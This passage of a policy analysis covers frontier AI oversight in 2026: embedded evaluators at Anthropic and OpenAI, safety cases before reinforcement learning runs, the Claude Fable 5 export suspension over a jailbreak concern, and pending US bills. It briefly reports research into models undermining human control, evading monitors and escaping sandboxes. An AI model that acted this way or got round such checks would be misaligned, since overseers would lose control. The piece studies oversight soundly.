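Six days later, Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no agreed standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should pay them. Anthropic pays Accenture directly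 for now, but says the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, these are that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, its pay should not depend on its findings, and it should have no other significant business with the companies it evaluates. Accenture appears to fail the last condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. Accenture's evaluators therefore have more to lose from angering Anthropic than a non-profit would, though this does not prove they will be lenient. Anthropic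 was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own money.

The terms OpenAI published for outside assessors on 22 September included time for the company to fix a problem before anyone disclosed it, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay makes sense if disclosing a flaw would help someone exploit it, but a long one would keep the public from knowing that the company had failed.

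On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's own tests had missed, and test the monitoring system. Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal mechanisms of models, would help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this arrangement to contract work.

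Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed public terms. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, about 500 working days in total, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

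Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms are a clear improvement on the summer pilot. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

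Several researchers said OpenAI's terms for assessors fell short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff they speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these details come largely from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

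Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation. An employee with a serious complaint might well keep quiet. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

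By early December, both companies had appointed evaluators, and OpenAI had agreed to narrower access than Altman had promised. Apollo's four months cannot end before mid-March 2027. OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, in which the largest developers accepted outside auditors. The accord is also voluntary. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that members of Congress were circulating proposals to require continuous independent evaluation but had not yet agreed on what a law should contain.

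### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September OpenAI proposed something closer to a green-light review. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict and a rigorous argument harder to write than in aviation or nuclear power.

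Under the guidelines, developers should support such a case by checking their training tasks for ways to cheat, penalising models that exploit them, and recording how often a model recognises that it is being tested, with thresholds that would block the run. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise training might teach the model to write reasoning that earns a high score, and monitors would lose one of their best ways of spotting bad intentions.

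Developers should also assume that a model may try to escape. OpenAI suggests that, after a safety analysis, developers have partly trained models attack the isolated environments meant to contain them, then close any gaps the models find. They should also keep records of what agents do in storage that nobody can alter, and an automatic alert should be able to pause a run before it causes harm. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

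No other company has publicly come so close to requiring a green light before building. The proposal would not cover the first phase of training, in which a model learns from huge quantities of data, so a developer could create the base model without a safety case. But this would make the judges' job easier because they would have a partly trained model to test, whereas the training authorisation in *Certified Safe* depends mainly on forecasts.

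OpenAI's guidelines are much clearer about the evidence than about who should judge it. By November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, so it is unclear whether even the internal advisers must see every case. The American government's voluntary guidance of 16 October also leaves the decision inside the company. It advises developers to start or resume training only if their senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

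Senior leaders know the system well and can act quickly, but they also want the product finished. Their staff may hesitate to write a safety case that blocks it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches, resigned in October and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. He thought new rules would not be enough without a change of culture. Mowshowitz agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, because people determined to get around a rule usually can. One resignation cannot establish how OpenAI treats inconvenient evidence, but it is a reason to have a safety case read by someone other than the managers of the people who wrote it.

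The embedded evaluators are an obvious choice as judges. METR is already examining OpenAI's largest training run, and its staff would know what to look for in a safety case. But METR has few researchers, and OpenAI decides how much they see.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a shared standards body by early 2027, which could write a common test for safety cases. A common test would help with the problem that led Anthropic to drop its pledge. In December OpenAI proposed that all leading developers be required to show adequate safeguards before crossing a series of agreed thresholds, the first concerning how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, reports that OpenAI left open the exact threshold and how a developer would pass. If the developers also acted as judges,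 they would be approving one another's projects.

Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the American government has taken over AGI development, and proposes a board of technical experts to oversee it. Congress would give the board the legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models and any expansion of what they may do. The project would have to present a safety case at set checkpoints. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people managing the risk would not also be measuring it. Staff could formally dissent through a representative who kept their names secret.

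She takes no position on whether the government should run such a project. This kind of board could also oversee private companies, and it might be more independent there. A government racing to build AGI would be judging its own work, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. Binding every developer would require a law, but one company could start sooner by signing a public contract not to continue a training run until a named outside body had accepted its safety case. The two sides could later agree to change the contract, but the company could not lift the restriction alone.

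## Government review of frontier models in the United States

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring every developer to submit to a review. The Trump administration had set up voluntary testing instead. It had also used export controls to cut foreign users off from one company's newest models, and some observers concluded that the White House was already deciding which models companies could release.

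### From testing agreements to Executive Order 14409

For months, administration officials dismissed warnings that AI threatened national security. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) recounts that they dealt with AI mainly by trying to override state safety laws. He writes that their attitude changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities.

That spring the government agreed with developers to test their models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs the tests, could tell a company that a model was dangerous but could not stop its release. In May a draft executive order drew comparisons to an "FDA for AI", and the White House withdrew it the same month.

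President Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, in early June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its federal reviews of new frontier models as voluntary. Developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The reviews are meant for models that meet a classified threshold, and the order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

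Under the order, a developer does not have to prove that its model is safe, and no official has to approve the model. The thirty-day period is also a maximum, so a developer could presumably hand over a model two days before release and still claim to have taken part.

The administration finished the detailed framework for these reviews in August but kept it secret. Hiding some of it is defensible, since publishing the tests would help developers train models to pass them. But the threshold for review is also secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model that skipped review was one the government wanted to see. Federal reviews of pathogen research have a similar weakness, although funding agencies decide which projects to refer, whereas AI developers decide for themselves which models to submit.

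### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A few days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a widely available version of a more restricted model called Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards that passed risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to less capable models.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, delivered the directive. Its legal basis was the government's power over exports. Executive Order 14409 could not have supported it, because that order provides only for voluntary reviews. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the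 first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even within the United States, so the directive covered some of Anthropic's staff. Checking passports at login would not have been enough to comply, because other companies had built the models into their own software, where foreign employees might use them without an Anthropic account. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone.

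Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a possible "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it search for flaws in software. The company said it had not received detailed written support for this concern. Montti (2026), in *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections*, reports that Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and disputed the danger, saying the method exposed only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. If that is right, the suspension removed very little danger, but the claim comes from a company that wanted its product back on sale.

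The suspension lasted about 18 days and ended after the private negotiation that Londoño criticised. It may have ended because Anthropic fixed a fault, officials decided that the fault was minor, or the company agreed to something unrelated to safety.

Export controls were also poorly suited to the problem, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and the directive did not bar Americans from using the model. A law written for dangerous models could have let officials restrict the risky function for all users and keep the rest of the product available.

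### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. CityNews reports that the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. He called the accord "morally binding".

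Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, replied in October that moral authority was not enough. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes him as seeing "too much of a collective action problem", since a company that spends longer on safety may fall behind one that does not. The signatories partly answer this objection by making the same promise at the same time. But each still has to trust the others to keep it, and a competitor that did not sign is not bound by it.

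Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to manage the government's relations with developers. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), reports that by December the task force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the 31st of that month. A company can meet that deadline by signing a contract, before the auditor has examined anything. How useful the audit is will depend on what the company lets the auditor see.

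Others want the government itself to ask companies for more information. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This would help officials with a problem that an audit of the finished product can miss, because the audit happens after the AI has done its development work.

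### Does the administration already approve releases?

In the same Transformer article, Hashim writes that a bill requiring approval before release would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". He doesn't argue for this claim, but the Fable 5 episode is the best evidence for it. A developer that has watched the Commerce Department disable a rival's main product has a strong reason to ask officials before launching its own, and to agree to their voluntary requests, whatever the order says about licensing.

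Formally, a developer in the United States may release a frontier model without submitting it for government review. Tam, in *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the rules, says the administration has largely favoured voluntary, industry-led safeguards. The government acted against Fable 5 only after Anthropic had launched it.

Anthropic said officials had assured the company that the model was safe, but the government suspended it days after launch. The FDA can also withdraw a drug's approval, but it has to follow a legal procedure and give its reasons.

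Hashim's claim is therefore too strong. The administration has shown that it can veto a model, but not that companies need its approval or can rely on it. Londoño may be right that this is worse than formal licensing, since developers have to guess what officials will tolerate and the public has no assurance that anyone has checked a model. The government could settle the question by publishing how many models developers submitted, how long each review took, and whether any company released a model over officials' objections.

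### From FRONTIER to SAFE

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed compulsory testing in 2025. Their bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Bullock thought it was the best federal plan yet for frontier safety, but that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

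The July bill would require any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about the model and report incidents, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. A developer with $50 million in revenue that had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that a new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

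*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That threshold is low for a catastrophe, since a large industrial accident would meet it. The word "imminent" is much harder to satisfy. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of helping somebody kill a million people over the next two years. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, but a company's lawyers could argue that the risk is not imminent, and they might win.

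The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the day after the text's 22 July date, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The recent Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it. The bill also covers a system only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, that would exempt most new models at the time when officials know least about them.

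By September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. After the November elections, the sponsors of new bills mostly gave up on overriding state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which she summarised on 19 November, would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not formally joined her bill.

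The SAFE AI Act is the most detailed proposal for review by government judges. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on the same day as Trahan's summary, and a discussion draft followed. The Act would include civil penalties and emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

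Hashim considers this bill the strongest of the main ones. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. The model would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block its release. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. The bill therefore combines regulation with liability, as Shavell recommended when neither is enough by itself.

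Schiff introduced the third bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Hashim describes the bill as a full licensing regime, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations would evaluate the models, whereas the SAFE AI Act would use government staff. Private organisations could probably start sooner and pay higher salaries. But if developers may choose among them, Congress would have to stop companies from picking a lenient one.

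### Anthropic's draft and Jayapal's charters

In October Politico obtained Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each developer periodically. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. If they found an imminent danger, they would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it.

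The government could block a model's release or use only through a federal judge, and only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The Fable 5 case supports him, since the Commerce Department stopped that model with a directive. But Anthropic had just lost its two best models for 18 days without seeing detailed written evidence, and a judge would have been a sensible protection against that. The draft's weakness is its requirement that harm be imminent, rather than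 its use of a judge. A court could still rule within days under a test without that requirement.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, would regulate AI companies as well as their models. Her National AI Charter Act is a framework modeled on bank charters, and it has not been introduced as a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would approve charters for AI companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve them for smaller companies. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. Executives would certify their company's safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, and companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before releasing them.

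Congress is a strange choice to judge a technical question. It is independent of AI companies in the sense that it does not own them, but its members take campaign donations, and a company seeking a charter would have a reason to offer favours in the districts of undecided members. Jayapal's plan also includes measures that have little to do with accidents, such as union seats on company boards and a ban on owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. Those may be good ideas, but they give people who would accept the safety review other reasons to vote against the plan.

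| Proposal | Judge | Stage | Standard | Power to block | Status and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MONITOR Act (Schiff)** | Private verification organisations and a Commerce Department regulator | Before release | Government approval after evaluation | Yes, no release without approval | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
| **SAFE AI Act (draft)** | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal use and before release | Safety standards set by the government | Yes, through the commerce secretary | Emergency orders almost at once; most rules after 18 months |
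| **Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan)** | Private verification organisations | No approval stage | No binding federal safety standards | Yes, for dangerous models | Summary published 19 November 2026 |
| **Anthropic's draft** | Registered evaluators, then a federal judge | Periodic evaluation | Imminent risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage | Only through the judge | Draft leaked in October 2026 |
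| **National AI Charter Act (Jayapal)** | Congress or a new charter authority | Before operating, and before release of high-risk systems | Company conditions, plus a demonstration of safety | Yes, by refusing a charter or a release | Framework published 1 October 2026 |

The standards are the least developed part of all five. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal plan from OpenAI because its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that nobody has developed yet. The same objection applies to a bill that tells officials to set safety standards. Hashim complains that 18 months is far too long to wait for most of the SAFE AI Act to take effect, and a model released on the day the act passed might indeed be obsolete before the main rules applied. But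 officials would need some of that time to work out what to measure. Congress could shorten the delay by requiring developers to give evaluators access immediately and setting the pass marks later.

### Which proposals would act before training?

None of the five proposals would clearly require a separate approval for each training run. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to controlling training. It would let CAISI require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow, or to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could include computing power. These limits could prevent a company from starting a run that would break them, even if nobody had reviewed that run. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim thinks this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

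Under Jayapal's proposal, a company would need a charter to operate lawfully, and therefore before it could train a model. Once it had a charter, it could presumably train any system without further restriction until it wanted to release a high-risk one. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend development, which might include a training run, but only after finding an imminent danger. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and Anthropic's draft covers release and use. Among the bills in Congress, only the Sanders and Casar ban on superintelligence would require companies to submit plans before developing an advanced system.

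On 30 November, six weeks after Anthropic's draft leaked, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a five-principle outline for legislation that went further than the draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and that independent tests would be compulsory. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the outline, says the government could block training if a model's abilities passed certain limits before its safeguards had improved to match. The outline would let states pass stricter laws, whereas the October draft would have overridden some of them.

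The outline also includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to help build its successor. Amodei wants people to have time to understand each model before it shapes the next. How much the wait slows development depends on how much of the work the new model would have done. If human researchers and the previous model can carry on in the meantime, a 60-day wait might delay the next model by only a week or two. If AI does nearly all the research, the same wait would delay it by the full 60 days. Amodei would protect the American lead by tightening export controls on China, including on remote access to data centres.

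Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. It plans to wait 14 days after training an advanced model before using it for this kind of research. It has also delayed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. The delay costs more than a public statement would, but the company chose both periods and can change them. In response to the outline, Casar said that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks that stopping development is neither possible nor desirable.

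### When the reviewer runs late

Developers want a deadline for any review, so that an official cannot block a launch by staying silent. But a model can then ship when the reviewer runs late, as happened with at least one of the drugs Frances Kelsey was reviewing. Executive Order 14409 has a milder form of this weakness, because the developer can release a model on its chosen date even if the testers have not finished.

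A rule that releases every model whose review is overdue would tend to release the ones that most needed a longer review. If testers finish four reviews in five on time, the fifth is likely to be late because the model did something puzzling, or because its abilities were new and the testers had to invent a way of measuring them. A developer could make the problem worse by answering questions slowly or by submitting a model just after several rivals had.

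Amodei's 60 to 90 days would not solve the problem either if the company may use its model once the wait ends, regardless of what the evaluators have found. A better rule would pause the review period whenever the reviewer was waiting for the developer. At the deadline, the reviewer could allow a small trial release or publicly explain why it needed a fixed extension. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators would also help, since they could begin studying a model during development.

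Even if Congress passed one of these bills, the president could veto it. In September Trump called the claim that AI will take over the world a hoax. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If every member voted, they would need the support of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor at the start of December, and the other two main bills had none.
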